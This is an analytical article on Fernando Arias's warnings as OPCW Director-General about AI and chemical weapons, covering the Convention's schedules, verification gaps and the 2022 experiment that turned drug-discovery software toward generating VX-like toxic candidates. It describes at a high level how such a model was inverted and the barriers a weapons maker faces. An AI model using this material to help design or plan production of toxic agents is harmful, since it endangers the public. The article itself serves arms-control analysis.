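# Fernando Arias on AI and the barriers to making chemical weapons

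## Fernando Arias, the OPCW and the treaty banning chemical weapons

Fernando Arias, a Spanish diplomat, was Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from July 2018 to July 2026. The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the treaty banning chemical weapons. In his later years there, Arias warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could help people design new poisons and find ways of making them that existing controls would miss. Understanding his warning requires some knowledge of the treaty, which bans much more than the OPCW's inspectors can look for.

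Arias became a diplomat in 1979. He was Spain's ambassador to the Netherlands and its representative to the OPCW from 2014 to 2018, according to the biography on the OPCW's *Director-General* page. His first term as Director-General ran from 25 July 2018 to 24 July 2022 and his second ended on 24 July 2026, according to the OPCW's *Renewal of the Appointment of the Director-General* (2021). The treaty allows no third term. His successor is Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland, the first woman in the post, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Names New Director-General* (2026). Her term began on 25 July 2026 and ends on 24 July 2030, according to the OPCW's *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025).

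The treaty banning chemical weapons is the Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention), in force since April 1997. Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), who both work on science policy at the OPCW, count 193 member states and only four countries outside the Convention in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change*. The member states have authority over the OPCW. Under Article VIII, *The Organization*, they all meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties, and they elect 41 members to an Executive Council, which supervises the work between conferences. The Director-General heads the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors.

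### The ban and the lists

The Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, a rule called the general purpose criterion, so the term covers much more than shells full of nerve gas. Article II, in the text that the OPCW publishes, counts as chemical weapons all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals from which they are made), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even then, the types and quantities have to fit the purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

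Read strictly, the Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose for it. A waterworks can lawfully hold chlorine, but packing the same chlorine into a bomb is unlawful. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* states explicitly that a chemical intended for weapons purposes counts whether or not the Convention lists it. The ban therefore covers a newly invented molecule as soon as someone makes it in order to hurt people.

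A case from early 2026 put the criterion to use. On 14 February five European governments announced that their laboratories had found a toxin called epibatidine in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) describes poisoning as the "highly likely" cause of his death. Epibatidine comes from South American frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia. Russia had said that Navalny died of natural causes. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports that Russia's representative at the OPCW also made a legal objection, arguing that toxins belong exclusively under the Biological Weapons Convention. The choice of treaty matters because that convention has no body like the OPCW to carry it out.

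Arias wrote back to the five governments on 2 March, and on 10 March he gave the Executive Council the same answer, recorded in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). He said the Convention covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory. Chemists have made epibatidine since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but they gave it up because the margin of safety was too narrow. The Convention permits such medical research, but the same molecule is a chemical weapon if it is given to a prisoner to kill him. Arias added that the biological treaty could apply as well. He did not say that Navalny had been poisoned, or by whom, and he referred to a toxin "reportedly identified".

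He seems plainly right on the Convention's text. Article II covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", and the Convention's lists include two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, which would be odd if it didn't cover toxins. Epibatidine is not listed, but under the general purpose criterion a chemical does not have to be listed to be covered.

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and the Secretariat's inspectors then check. Its introduction states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They are ordered roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare, according to the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016). Schedule 1 covers agents that states have developed or used as weapons and that have hardly any other use, while Schedule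 3 covers chemicals that ordinary industry makes in large amounts. Many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must also declare themselves and admit inspectors, because their equipment is versatile enough to make other things.

In his published statement to the Council, Arias said that 130 of the 200 industrial inspections in 2025 were at plants in this last group and only 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities. He said in a farewell interview, Diplomat Magazine's *Reflections on Eight Years of Collaborative Work* (2026), that the Secretariat monitors nearly 5,000 sites. At the 2025 rate, inspectors visit roughly one site in 25 each year. Arias also told the Council that rising costs and worsening security might prevent inspectors from completing the 210 inspections planned for 2026.

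The ban therefore covers any new poison, but nobody has to declare it by name, so an inspector who compares a plant with its declaration has no entry to look for. This gap in verification is much older than generative AI, but a large part of Arias's worry about AI concerns it.

### What a Director-General can do about it

Arias could not close the gap by adding chemicals to the schedules himself, because under Article XV, *Amendments*, only a member state can propose a change. The Director-General circulates the proposal and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Council has 90 days from receiving it to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends adoption, the change passes unless a member state objects within a further 90 days. The new entry then normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members. These periods add up to about a year if no state objects.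 If one does, the next Conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

In practice the members have been slow to start the procedure, and they left the schedules unchanged for 22 years. In 2018 someone used a novichok nerve agent in an attack in England, and in November 2019 the members added chemicals of that family to Schedule 1. China Daily reported at the time that Canada, the Netherlands and the United States had made one proposal and Russia another. Arias told Diplomat Magazine that he expected the schedules to need more changes of this kind, and that political tension made any substantive amendment of the Convention itself extremely difficult.

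Under Article VIII, the Director-General appoints the members of the Scientific Advisory Board after consulting the member states. The board's 25 independent scientists advise on developments that could affect the Convention. The Director-General can also set up temporary working groups on particular questions, and Arias created one on AI in December 2024. He briefed the Council at its sessions and could put any subject before it. He could not take instructions from any government, including his own.

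He could not do much without the governments either. After allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, Arias told the Council in the March 2026 statement that the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative in situations such as this". He had even less power over private companies, because the Convention binds states, which are then supposed to pass laws that bind the people and firms on their territory. Nothing in Article VIII gives the Director-General power to regulate an AI developer, demand a test of its models or fine it. Arias (2025) wrote in *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* that a third of the members had yet to adopt comprehensive national laws. A warning to governments was therefore close to the strongest measure he had.

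### After the stockpiles

For most of its history, the OPCW dealt mainly with weapons that already existed. Countries declared their stocks and destroyed them while inspectors watched. The OPCW (2023) confirmed on 7 July 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last munition from its declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky, bringing the total destroyed by all countries to 72,304 tonnes.

The 2023 milestone covers only the weapons that governments had declared. In May 2026 the Secretariat, with the help of Syria's new government, discovered 42 aerial bombs that the ousted Assad regime had never declared, and in August it verified their destruction, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

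Some of the people who negotiated the Convention had expected the OPCW to shrink to a small office, or to close, once the stocks were gone. Arias (2024), in *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW*, argued instead that it had an "open-ended agenda" of preventing chemical weapons from re-emerging, and he gave new technology as one of the reasons. The head of an organisation whose original task has ended has some interest in finding it another, which is a reason to check his claims about technology against other evidence, though not to dismiss them. Preventing new weapons is a different kind of task from counting a declared stockpile, because inspectors and the governments behind them have to judge who might try to make a weapon and what would stop them.

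### What stands in a maker's way

Quite a lot would. Anyone who sets out to make a chemical weapon has, roughly, five things to get through:

1. Choosing a chemical that would do the harm intended.
2. Planning how to make it, since a formula is not a method.
3. Getting the materials, meaning both ingredients and equipment, some of which governments and suppliers watch.
4. Producing it in the quantity wanted, without poisoning the people doing the work or attracting notice.
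5. Delivering it to the victims in a form that still does harm.

The list is a simplification, and the barriers are not equally high for everyone. A state can overcome all of them with time and money. Syria's first declaration, as Arias describes it, listed 27 production facilities and 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons from a four-decade programme, and none of that needed AI. A non-state actor, such as a terrorist group, usually has no plant and few trained chemists, so production is probably its hardest barrier. Much of what a good chemist knows is tacit knowledge, practical skill that comes from doing the work and that written instructions do not fully convey.

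Generative models, which are AI systems that learn from a large collection of examples and then produce new ones, can help with choosing a chemical. A model trained on molecules proposes structures that look chemically plausible and may not be in any catalogue. Plausibility alone is of little use, so drug designers combine the model with a second program that predicts properties such as solubility or toxicity from a structure, and they keep the candidates with the best scores. These scores are estimates, and nobody knows whether a substance is stable or behaves as predicted until a chemist makes and tests it.

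Chemists plan a synthesis by retrosynthesis, working backwards from a target molecule to simpler chemicals from which it could be made. They have long done this by hand. Software uses records of known reactions to suggest ingredients that might combine to give the target, then repeats the process for each ingredient until it reaches chemicals that a laboratory can obtain. It produces one or more proposed routes, any of which may fail in the laboratory. Clapham and Hotchkiss list such tools among the uses of AI in chemical synthesis, along with the prediction of toxicity and other properties. Retrosynthesis also indirectly affects the third barrier, because a different route can require different ingredients, and a control on one ingredient does not block a route that avoids it.

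Neither tool carries out a reaction. Arias acknowledged to Diplomat Magazine in June 2026 that the step from a formula to the actual production of a chemical "remains complicated" for the time being. But AI can also be used beyond the planning stage. Clapham and Hotchkiss mention AI that adjusts reaction conditions and robots that carry out syntheses, both of which bear on production, and they discuss drones as a means of delivery. Users can ask general-purpose chatbots, by contrast, about any of the five.

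The Convention's controls apply mostly to materials and production. Inspectors visit plants and check declarations of listed chemicals. They do not monitor the choice of a molecule or the planning of a route, which happen on paper or on a computer and are the two steps that generative models and retrosynthesis tools most directly make easier. A small group that cannot produce the chemical gains little from a better choice of chemical, but a government with its own plants and chemists might gain rather more if it is looking for an agent that appears on no schedule.

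## What Arias said about AI in his speeches and Council statements

On 10 October 2023, three months after the OPCW confirmed that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed, Arias told the Executive Council that AI "could also facilitate the re-emergence of chemical weapons". In the OPCW's published text, he gave two examples of misuse, neither of which inspectors monitor. People could use AI to design chemicals with chosen properties, "including high toxicity", or to find new ways of making chemical weapons that avoid the classical precursors and so get round the schedules.

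Arias gave the warning in a few sentences of a long statement that was mostly about Syria, Ukraine, the Secretariat's work and the next two-year budget. Just before the warning, he promised "countless benefits" from the same technologies, and he expected them to strengthen verification.

### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

He was more specific about the benefits when all the member states met on 27 November 2023. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2023), he described AI that designs and screens candidate drugs, and laboratory robots that make chemicals more easily and safely. AI had also generated data on chemicals newly added to the schedules, such as their toxicity and how fast they break down in water. The Scientific Advisory Board had found gaps in what was known about these chemicals, and the data could help people decide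 how to protect themselves and clean up after an incident. Someone planning a poisoning could also use a program that predicts toxicity.

Arias then repeated the point about production routes and added the board's warning that someone could combine AI with crop-spraying drones to deliver a chemical weapon.

Arias made his strongest statement on 5 March 2024, again before the Council. According to the OPCW text, he said that AI can rapidly generate formulas for a large number of new toxic substances, and that this risked "rendering obsolete the content of the Annex on Chemicals", which contains the schedules. He said this would in turn threaten the object and purpose of the Convention. He also cited evidence for the first time in these statements, saying that in tests, AI-based software had identified thousands of toxic structures in a few hours. He called the results disturbing but did not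 name or date the tests. He added that AI combined with chemistry, biotechnology, robotics and drones could "greatly boost capabilities beyond what each technology can achieve in isolation".

Arias said he had already made the point about new formulas to the member states in November and repeated it in meetings with officials. The discussion of AI in the published November speech covers routes and drones, and mentions the design of new molecules only as a benefit. He may have warned about new formulas in the meetings, or departed from his text when he gave the speech.

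In March he also told the Council that he was preparing a small meeting with outside experts, partly to look for ways "to mitigate or neutralise such threats". By 28 June, after that meeting, he had lowered his expectations. At a conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction, he said that "we will not be able to neutralise completely" the risks of AI, according to The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi. He called AI a "high risk" and "perhaps the most worrying, challenging factor" among the new technologies. His remark about neutralising the risks is hard to dispute but doesn't establish much, because nobody can completely neutralise the risks of ordinary industrial chemistry either. His claim that AI adds precision to weapons and "more lethality to existing weapons" is more contestable. Making existing weapons more lethal is different from inventing new poisons, and in the remarks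 that the newspaper quoted he did not explain how AI would do it.

In October 2024 Arias co-chaired the opening of a conference in Rabat on AI and the Convention. Morocco's news agency, MAP, quoted the Moroccan minister, Bourita, but not Arias, in its report. According to the OPCW text, Arias told the Council in March 2025 that the outcome had been "remarkable" and that the conference had reaffirmed that AI might present challenges to the Convention and "may also greatly assist" the Secretariat.

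Arias gave the most detailed version of his warning on 12 November 2024, at a European Union conference on disarmament in Brussels. In *Keynote Speech by the Director-General of the OPCW, Ambassador Fernando Arias*, Arias (2024) listed eight areas in which he expected AI to affect the OPCW directly. Four concerned production: automated equipment, 3D printing of laboratory apparatus, laboratories small enough to be hard to detect, and "cloud laboratories", which carry out experiments on instructions sent over the internet. The others were new toxic formulas, drones, cheaper weaponisation and disinformation about the OPCW's work. He also said that the Scientific Advisory Board had held a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, so the OPCW's interest in the subject predates his October 2023 warning.

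In Brussels he also said that a new formula is only a start, because production takes money, special equipment and significant expertise, which made it an "extremely difficult task" for non-state actors. But he expected this to change "soon, and we don't know exactly when, but soon", when AI-powered production would come "within the reach of more people". He said that "every indication" pointed that way but cited none. About a year and a half later, in his farewell interview, he still described production as complicated, so by his own account the change had not yet happened. The forecast may still come true, but he described no sign by which anyone could tell that it was happening.

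### A change of emphasis

From 2025, Arias spoke of AI more as something that strengthens other technologies than as a danger in itself. His June 2025 article for Arms Control Today discussed drones, 3D printing, automation and very small laboratories. It mentioned AI only once, saying that the efficiency and power of these technologies had "increased exponentially" with AI, but gave no figures. Arias credited the design of new chemicals to quantum computing, which is odd because the tests he had described to the Council fifteen months earlier used AI software.

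The article explained how automation and local printing of equipment make an illicit laboratory harder to find, which the earlier statements had left out. Automation reduces the number of people who know what a laboratory is doing, which means fewer leaks. Printing equipment locally avoids the scrutiny that comes with international trade. Neither makes the chemistry easier, but concealment may be the greater worry for an organisation of inspectors.

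In July 2025, Arias asked how many people might have died if Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had had modern drones, automated laboratories and better methods for making known poisons or designing new ones, with "everything boosted with the use of AI" (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session*, 2025). The example is vivid, but it leaves open how much of the difference would come from AI rather than from other technologies such as drones.

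By October 2025 drones had a larger place in his statements. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), he reported that "emerging technologies" was now on the agenda of every regular Council session, that a working group was studying AI, and that the Secretariat was turning its attention to drones as well. In the OPCW text of his March 2026 Council statement, he said in one sentence that the Secretariat "remains alert to the misuse" of AI and drones. He then gave a full paragraph to drones, including their possible use by non-state actors to spread toxic chemicals, but no similar paragraph to the misuse of AI. He referred members to the working group's report and described an AI-supported platform, introduced in 2025, that scans scientific publications, patents and news for technology the inspectors might use.

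One likely reason is that the Secretariat had physical evidence from a drone to analyse. Arias told the Council in July 2025 that the samples Ukraine handed over after an incident that February included the remains of a drone, and that a laboratory found very low levels of CS, a riot control agent, on its frame. He had no comparable evidence about AI to report. The working group was also still active for most of this period, and a Director-General might reasonably leave AI to it.

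Arias repeated his original warning in his farewell interview with Diplomat Magazine, online by mid-June 2026, saying that formulas for new and extremely toxic chemicals could now be generated "quickly, easily and cheaply", without much manual research or laboratory capacity. He also said that AI improved the OPCW's laboratory work and had uses in inspections, investigations, forensics and sampling. In March 2024 he had described a threat to the Convention itself, but he now called it "resilient and technically sound", with a rigorous verification regime, even if its text was "showing its age".

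Another possible explanation for what Arias said about AI is that a new danger could help justify a larger budget, though he did not ask for much. In March 2025, he told the Council that the Secretariat would need additional resources for AI expertise and tools. By July, however, he planned to pay for the expertise by redirecting existing funds, at no extra cost to the members.

### Who would do it, and on what evidence

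Taken together, the statements contain four claims about AI, and Arias did not support them equally well.

| Claim | When he made it | Who he said might do it | Evidence he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can design highly toxic molecules | October 2023, March and November 2024, June 2026 | Nobody in 2023 or 2024; "malicious actors" in 2026 | The unnamed software tests, in March 2024 |
| AI can find production routes that avoid listed precursors | October and November 2023 | Nobody | None |
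| Cheap, accessible technology helps non-state actors | March and November 2024, June and July 2025 | Non-state actors; in July 2025, Aum Shinrikyo as a hypothetical case | None that involved AI |
| AI combined with drones, robotics or biotechnology does more than each alone | October and November 2023, March 2024, June and July 2025 | Mostly nobody; Aum Shinrikyo in July 2025 | The Scientific Advisory Board's caution about drones |

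He came closest to citing a real case of terrorists using AI in October 2023, when he told the Council about a British student convicted of building a drone for Islamic State. He said the student had used a 3D printer and kept notebooks of recipes. Arias did not mention AI. The Secretariat's yearly note on terrorism, which covers the twelve months to early February 2026, also gives no example of terrorists using AI (OPCW, 2026). Its paragraph on AI describes a training workshop in Shanghai. The three outside speakers who addressed the OPCW's working group on terrorism in 2025 discussed chemical security, terrorist use of weapons in general, and drones.

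Arias did not name a government as a likely user of AI for chemical weapons in any of these passages. This is the most important omission, because governments have the plants and chemists that he said non-state actors lack. His public warnings focused on non-state actors, who would find it hardest to act on what they got from AI. Perhaps he was being diplomatic. He answered to 193 governments, several of which were accusing one another of using chemical weapons, and a warning about terrorists would offend none of them.

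In a June 2024 speech to the United Nations disarmament fellows, a group of young diplomats, the speaker warned that technologies such as AI, 3D printing and synthetic biology could inflict "potentially enormous damage if used for malicious purposes" (OPCW, 2024). The speech is on the OPCW's website, but the speaker was not Arias, because the text refers to "the Director-General" as someone else. Arias's deputy had welcomed the fellows in September 2022 (Melono, 2022, *Welcome Remarks by the Deputy Director-General of the OPCW, Ms Odette Melono*).

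### Could AI make the schedules obsolete?

In March 2024, Arias argued, roughly, that AI can quickly produce formulas for many new toxic substances, while the schedules cover only chemicals that the members have chosen to list. He argued that the schedules could therefore become obsolete, which would weaken the verification that relies on them, and that without working verification the Convention could no longer serve its purpose.

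Arias presumably meant that violations would be harder to notice, since the general purpose criterion would still ban the new substances as weapons. Governments accept the ban partly because they expect the OPCW to detect cheating by others, and a government that stopped expecting this would have less reason to comply. So the last part of his argument is reasonable, provided that verification did fail.

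The weak part of the argument is the claim that new formulas make the schedules obsolete. A formula on a computer doesn't make any plant's declaration less accurate. The schedules lose some of their value only when somebody makes an unlisted chemical instead of a listed one, and that person needs a reason to prefer it. A molecule newly proposed by software has no record of working and no proven method of production. A government that wanted to escape notice might accept these drawbacks and spend years working on them, but few terrorist groups would. Some entries in the schedules also cover whole families of related molecules, so a new formula may already be covered.

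The schedules were already incomplete without AI. The novichok agents were missing from them in 2018, and epibatidine still is. AI could add many more omissions, which matters, but the schedules would not be obsolete. They would still cover agents that states are known to have produced as weapons, and those remain the obvious choice for anyone who wants a weapon that works.

Speed is a better argument for Arias's side. The members need about a year to add a chemical even when nobody objects, while the software he described produced thousands of candidates in a few hours. The members can't keep up, and it would be unwise to try. Listing thousands of untested formulas would force companies to check their products against chemicals that nobody makes, and it would amount to publishing a catalogue of suggested poisons.

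If AI-designed agents become a practical problem, most of the remedy will have to come from controls that do not depend on a chemical's name. Inspections of plants that make unlisted organic chemicals are one existing example. According to the same note on terrorism, the Secretariat has also been drafting "Know Your Customer" guidelines to help sellers of chemicals check who is buying and why. National law matters even more, because national police and courts enforce the ban against individuals. By the Secretariat's count, 131 of the 193 member states have reported laws covering all the basic measures. In the other 62, the laws are partial, missing or unreported, and the ban on a newly invented poison may be unenforceable.

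Arias had a stronger case in the claim he made in late 2023 but left out of both the Brussels speech and the farewell interview. The schedules list precursors as well as finished agents so that inspectors can detect a weapon while it is still being made. If software found a workable route to a known agent from unlisted ingredients, the maker would avoid that check without relying on an untested molecule. The finished agent would still be on the schedules, and inspectors could still identify it from a sample, but they would have lost an early warning. Arias gave no example of AI finding such a route, and any proposed route would still have to work in a laboratory, but the possibility threatens the schedules more directly than a long list of new formulas does.

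In November 2025 Arias described an existing gap in verification that did not depend on AI. It concerned riot control agents such as CS, which police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. OPCW laboratories had confirmed CS in samples from the front line in Ukraine three times. Members must declare the riot control agents they hold but do not have to accept regular inspections of them, so the Secretariat cannot verify that they are used only as the Convention allows. Arias then added, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), that scientific progress now allowed people to develop and produce toxic chemicals that escape verification "for different reasons". He did not list the reasons or mention AI at that point, but he called this a new factor of risk and urged members to address it as a priority.

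## The 2022 drug-discovery experiment and how the OPCW responded

Arias gave only one piece of evidence for his warning about new molecules, a software test that he mentioned to the Executive Council in March 2024 without naming it. He was almost certainly referring to an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that uses AI to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. The experiment's scale and speed match his description, and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, had presented it at OPCW headquarters in June 2022.

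### How a drug company came to design poisons

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on scientific developments that could affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. In 2020 the company was invited to speak there about how someone might misuse AI made for drug discovery, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Ekins and his colleague Fabio Urbina had never considered the question, and they decided to answer it with an experiment. They wrote up the result with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in March 2022.

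Ekins reproduced the paper's opening page in a later slide presentation, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The page outlines the method. The company already had a generative model that worked with programs predicting what a molecule would do in the body. The scoring normally rewards a candidate's predicted effect on a disease and penalises its predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the team rewarded toxicity as well and steered the model towards compounds resembling the nerve agent VX.

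In less than six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX and many other known chemical warfare agents, which the team recognised by comparing the structures with public databases. According to Scientific American, the team had not given the software the exact structure of VX. Many others were new, and the program predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known warfare agent.

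The published paper omits the details of the method. The four authors withheld some, Spiez Laboratory reviewed the text before they submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. Ekins wrote in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the company also keeps the molecules private, although people have emailed to ask for them.

### What 40,000 predictions amount to

The experiment showed that a company with ordinary drug-discovery software could reverse the software's purpose and generate a long list of candidate poisons overnight, which even the paper's critics accept. But the figure of 40,000 is less informative than it looks, because it counts the molecules that met a threshold the team had chosen. A looser threshold or a longer run would presumably have produced more.

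Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Ekins called the work "incredibly preliminary" and wrote that the team had not looked into whether the new ones could be synthesised. He considered the software's rediscovery of VX "validation and a stopping point". The result showed that the software could arrive at real warfare agents, but the validation was limited because the team had steered it towards molecules like VX, which made known relatives likely to turn up. Finding known agents in the output also does not establish how accurate the scores are for the unknown ones.

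The prediction that some new molecules are more toxic than any known agent needs particular caution, because picking the highest scores from tens of thousands of estimates tends to select molecules whose toxicity the program has overestimated. Some may really be that toxic, but the experiment doesn't show which ones. It also doesn't show whether a molecule would remain stable in storage or could reach a victim in a harmful form.

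The only way to find out for certain would be to make new poisons. Ekins and Urbina did not do that, and they also decided against narrowing the list further by computer. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat. The lack of confirmation is the main weakness in the evidence, but responsible researchers could not have fixed it.

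### The critics and the authors' replies

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches in George Mason University's biodefence programme, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". She thought it premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown it made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, a specialist in quantitative science at Johns Hopkins University, replied in effect that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up the work. The two views are compatible, since faster design would mainly help a programme that could manage everything else.

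Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, argued against alarm at greater length. He agreed that the tools could be misused but said this had long been true, since anyone in the field knows that a program built to minimise toxicity can be made to maximise it. He thought the chance of an AI-designed agent ever becoming a practical threat was "very, very low". He argued that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was feasible and affordable to make, and that a weapon also needs physical properties that a toxicity score doesn't measure. Its designers might reasonably prefer a less toxic chemical that was easier to produce and handle.

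Von Csefalvay's main argument was that nobody needs a new nerve agent. The known ones are lethal enough, a new structure would not necessarily escape detection, and existing antidotes would work on new nerve agents as they do on old ones. This is persuasive if an attacker only wants to kill people, but less so if the attacker wants to avoid the Convention's controls or confuse investigators. He wrote that the only real novelty in chemical agents in recent decades was the possible use of a two-part agent to kill Kim Jong-nam, the North Korean leader's half-brother, in 2017. He overlooked the unlisted novichok agent used in England a year later, though that attack also supports part of his case, because nobody needed generative AI to develop the agent.

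Von Csefalvay conceded that an agent would interest bad actors if they could make it without any substance on the OPCW's lists, or if it escaped the usual methods of detection. He thought the models of 2022 did not help with either. The experiment provides no evidence against him, since it did not deal with synthesis or detection. Arias's claim that AI could find routes around the listed precursors therefore needs a different kind of evidence.

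The authors did not claim to have designed a usable weapon. Ekins told the critics that the aim was to raise the issue, because the data, algorithms and computers were now good enough for this kind of misuse. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for people who use AI in drug discovery. They were the paper's main audience, and most of its proposals were about them.

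The four returned to the subject that July in a letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), and in 2023 they published ten recommendations. These included ethics training for computing students, keeping a human involved in the process, waiting lists for access to powerful models, and online interfaces through which a developer can limit what users do. Von Csefalvay objected that such restrictions would hinder legitimate chemists without stopping a determined attacker who had scientists and a laboratory. He is probably right about governments, which could build their own models. A waiting list might do more to stop an amateur, although an amateur would also be the least able to make anything from the results.

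Ekins seems to have become less sure about publishing the paper. In his slides, he credited it with increasing interest in the misuse of AI, then asked whether it should have been published at all. He also worried that restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

### The workshop in The Hague and the board's report

The OPCW's first step on AI was a workshop on AI in chemistry, which its Scientific Advisory Board held with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) on 16 and 17 June 2022. Ekins was the first invited speaker and presented the experiment, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry*, the organisers' account of the meeting (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023).

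Saeed and colleagues, however, present the workshop as part of a long collaboration between the OPCW and IUPAC, and do not give the paper as a reason for holding it. The board was also preparing its five-yearly science and technology report for the member states. Ekins lists the OPCW's invitation among the approaches he received after publication, along with a meeting at the White House and a talk to the Australia Group, countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The paper may have influenced the choice of speakers more than the decision to meet.

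Other speakers described the software's limits. Marwin Segler of Microsoft called AI a source of ideas for competent chemists, and said it still had difficulty predicting reaction conditions, whether an experiment would succeed and how to scale it up. Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the concern about misuse was obvious but "should not be overblown", and that computer predictions of a molecule's properties were only predictions. He added that software for planning syntheses worked well for typical drug molecules but had difficulty with nerve agents. Richard Bourne of the University of Leeds was less reassuring, asking whether automated systems that design, make and test chemicals in a continuous cycle could serve a weapons programme.

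Ekins and his co-authors seem to have influenced the workshop's conclusions, or to have drawn some of their own conclusions from it. The organisers recommended talking to AI ethics institutes, building on the Hague Ethical Guidelines (the OPCW's published principles for chemists) and training scientists to recognise how others might misuse their work. All three proposals are among the ten recommendations of 2023. The organisers also thought more security around the software "may be appropriate".

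The board's five-yearly report (RC-5/DG.1) is dated 22 February 2023. It recommended that the OPCW closely monitor AI-assisted chemistry for opportunities as well as risks, according to *Atoms and Algorithms*, an OPCW slide presentation by Clapham, Hotchkiss and Povoden. Arias's formal reply, the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (RC-5/DG.2), has the same date. He began with the benefits, such as faster design of treatments for people exposed to chemical weapons. He then expressed particular concern about the "ease and speed" with which people might discover new toxic chemicals and new ways to make existing ones.

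Arias had put both parts of his October 2023 warning in writing eight months earlier, before the last declared stockpile was destroyed. His paragraphs on AI do not mention the drug company's experiment, which could have supported only the first part. The second part may have come from the workshop, where Segler and Coley had both discussed synthesis planning.

### Arias's version of the experiment

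In his March 2024 statement, Arias described the unnamed tests as an effort to "develop new toxic substances" and said the software had "identified" thousands of toxic structures. If he meant the 2022 experiment, he had the time about right and understated the number, but his wording makes the result sound more certain than it was.

Identifying a toxic structure normally means establishing that it is toxic. The software had predicted toxicity, and apart from the warfare agents chemists already knew, nobody had checked whether it was right. Nobody had developed a new substance either, since the molecules existed only as structures on a computer. A delegate hearing the statement could reasonably have concluded that a laboratory had produced, or at least confirmed, thousands of new poisons. Arias was speaking briefly to diplomats, and he or a speechwriter may have chosen the word "identified"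 loosely. However, he used the result to support the claim that AI could make the schedules obsolete, and the difference between a predicted poison and a real one matters for that claim.

The OPCW had the information to describe the experiment more carefully. Peter Hotchkiss, its science policy adviser, was one of the organisers who had published Coley's caution about predictions seven months before the speech. It would have been accurate, and still worrying, to say that software predicted thousands of structures would be highly toxic.

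### The steps of 2024

The small meeting with outside experts that Arias had announced in March took place in The Hague on 22 and 23 April 2024. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental organisation concerned with risks from AI, lists IBM, Google DeepMind, Accenture and academic institutions among the participants. The OPCW (2025) gave a broader reason for the meeting than one experiment, describing it as a response to concerns that member states had raised in recent years.

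A month later, the Scientific Advisory Board recommended a temporary working group on AI. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) gives the reasons as AI's growing influence on chemistry and the speed of its development. The board did not cite the experiment in its recommendation. It wanted the group to have specific questions to answer, and suggested that the Secretariat hire or borrow AI specialists.

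Arias accepted the proposal for a working group on 4 July 2024. His written reply, the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024), is more measured than his speech in March. He wrote that AI-supported methods of optimising and automating chemical production "tend to still be at the research stage" and require expertise and experience. He also noted that the chemist Bartosz Grzybowski, whose group develops software for planning syntheses, was already taking precautions against its misuse. The reply does not mention the 2022 experiment.

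The AI Research Challenge, which the Secretariat launched that summer, sought uses of AI that would help the OPCW. With money from the European Union and the United Kingdom, the OPCW (2024) offered four research teams one-year contracts worth up to €65,000 each. It suggested projects such as searching documents for emerging threats, extracting evidence from chemical samples and checking reports of chemical attacks against public information. The challenge followed the model of an earlier competition on using plants to detect exposure to chemicals. Clapham and colleagues report that it drew 22 proposals. The scheme was small, at most €260,000 in all, and it addressed the opportunities in the board's 2023 advice more than the risks.

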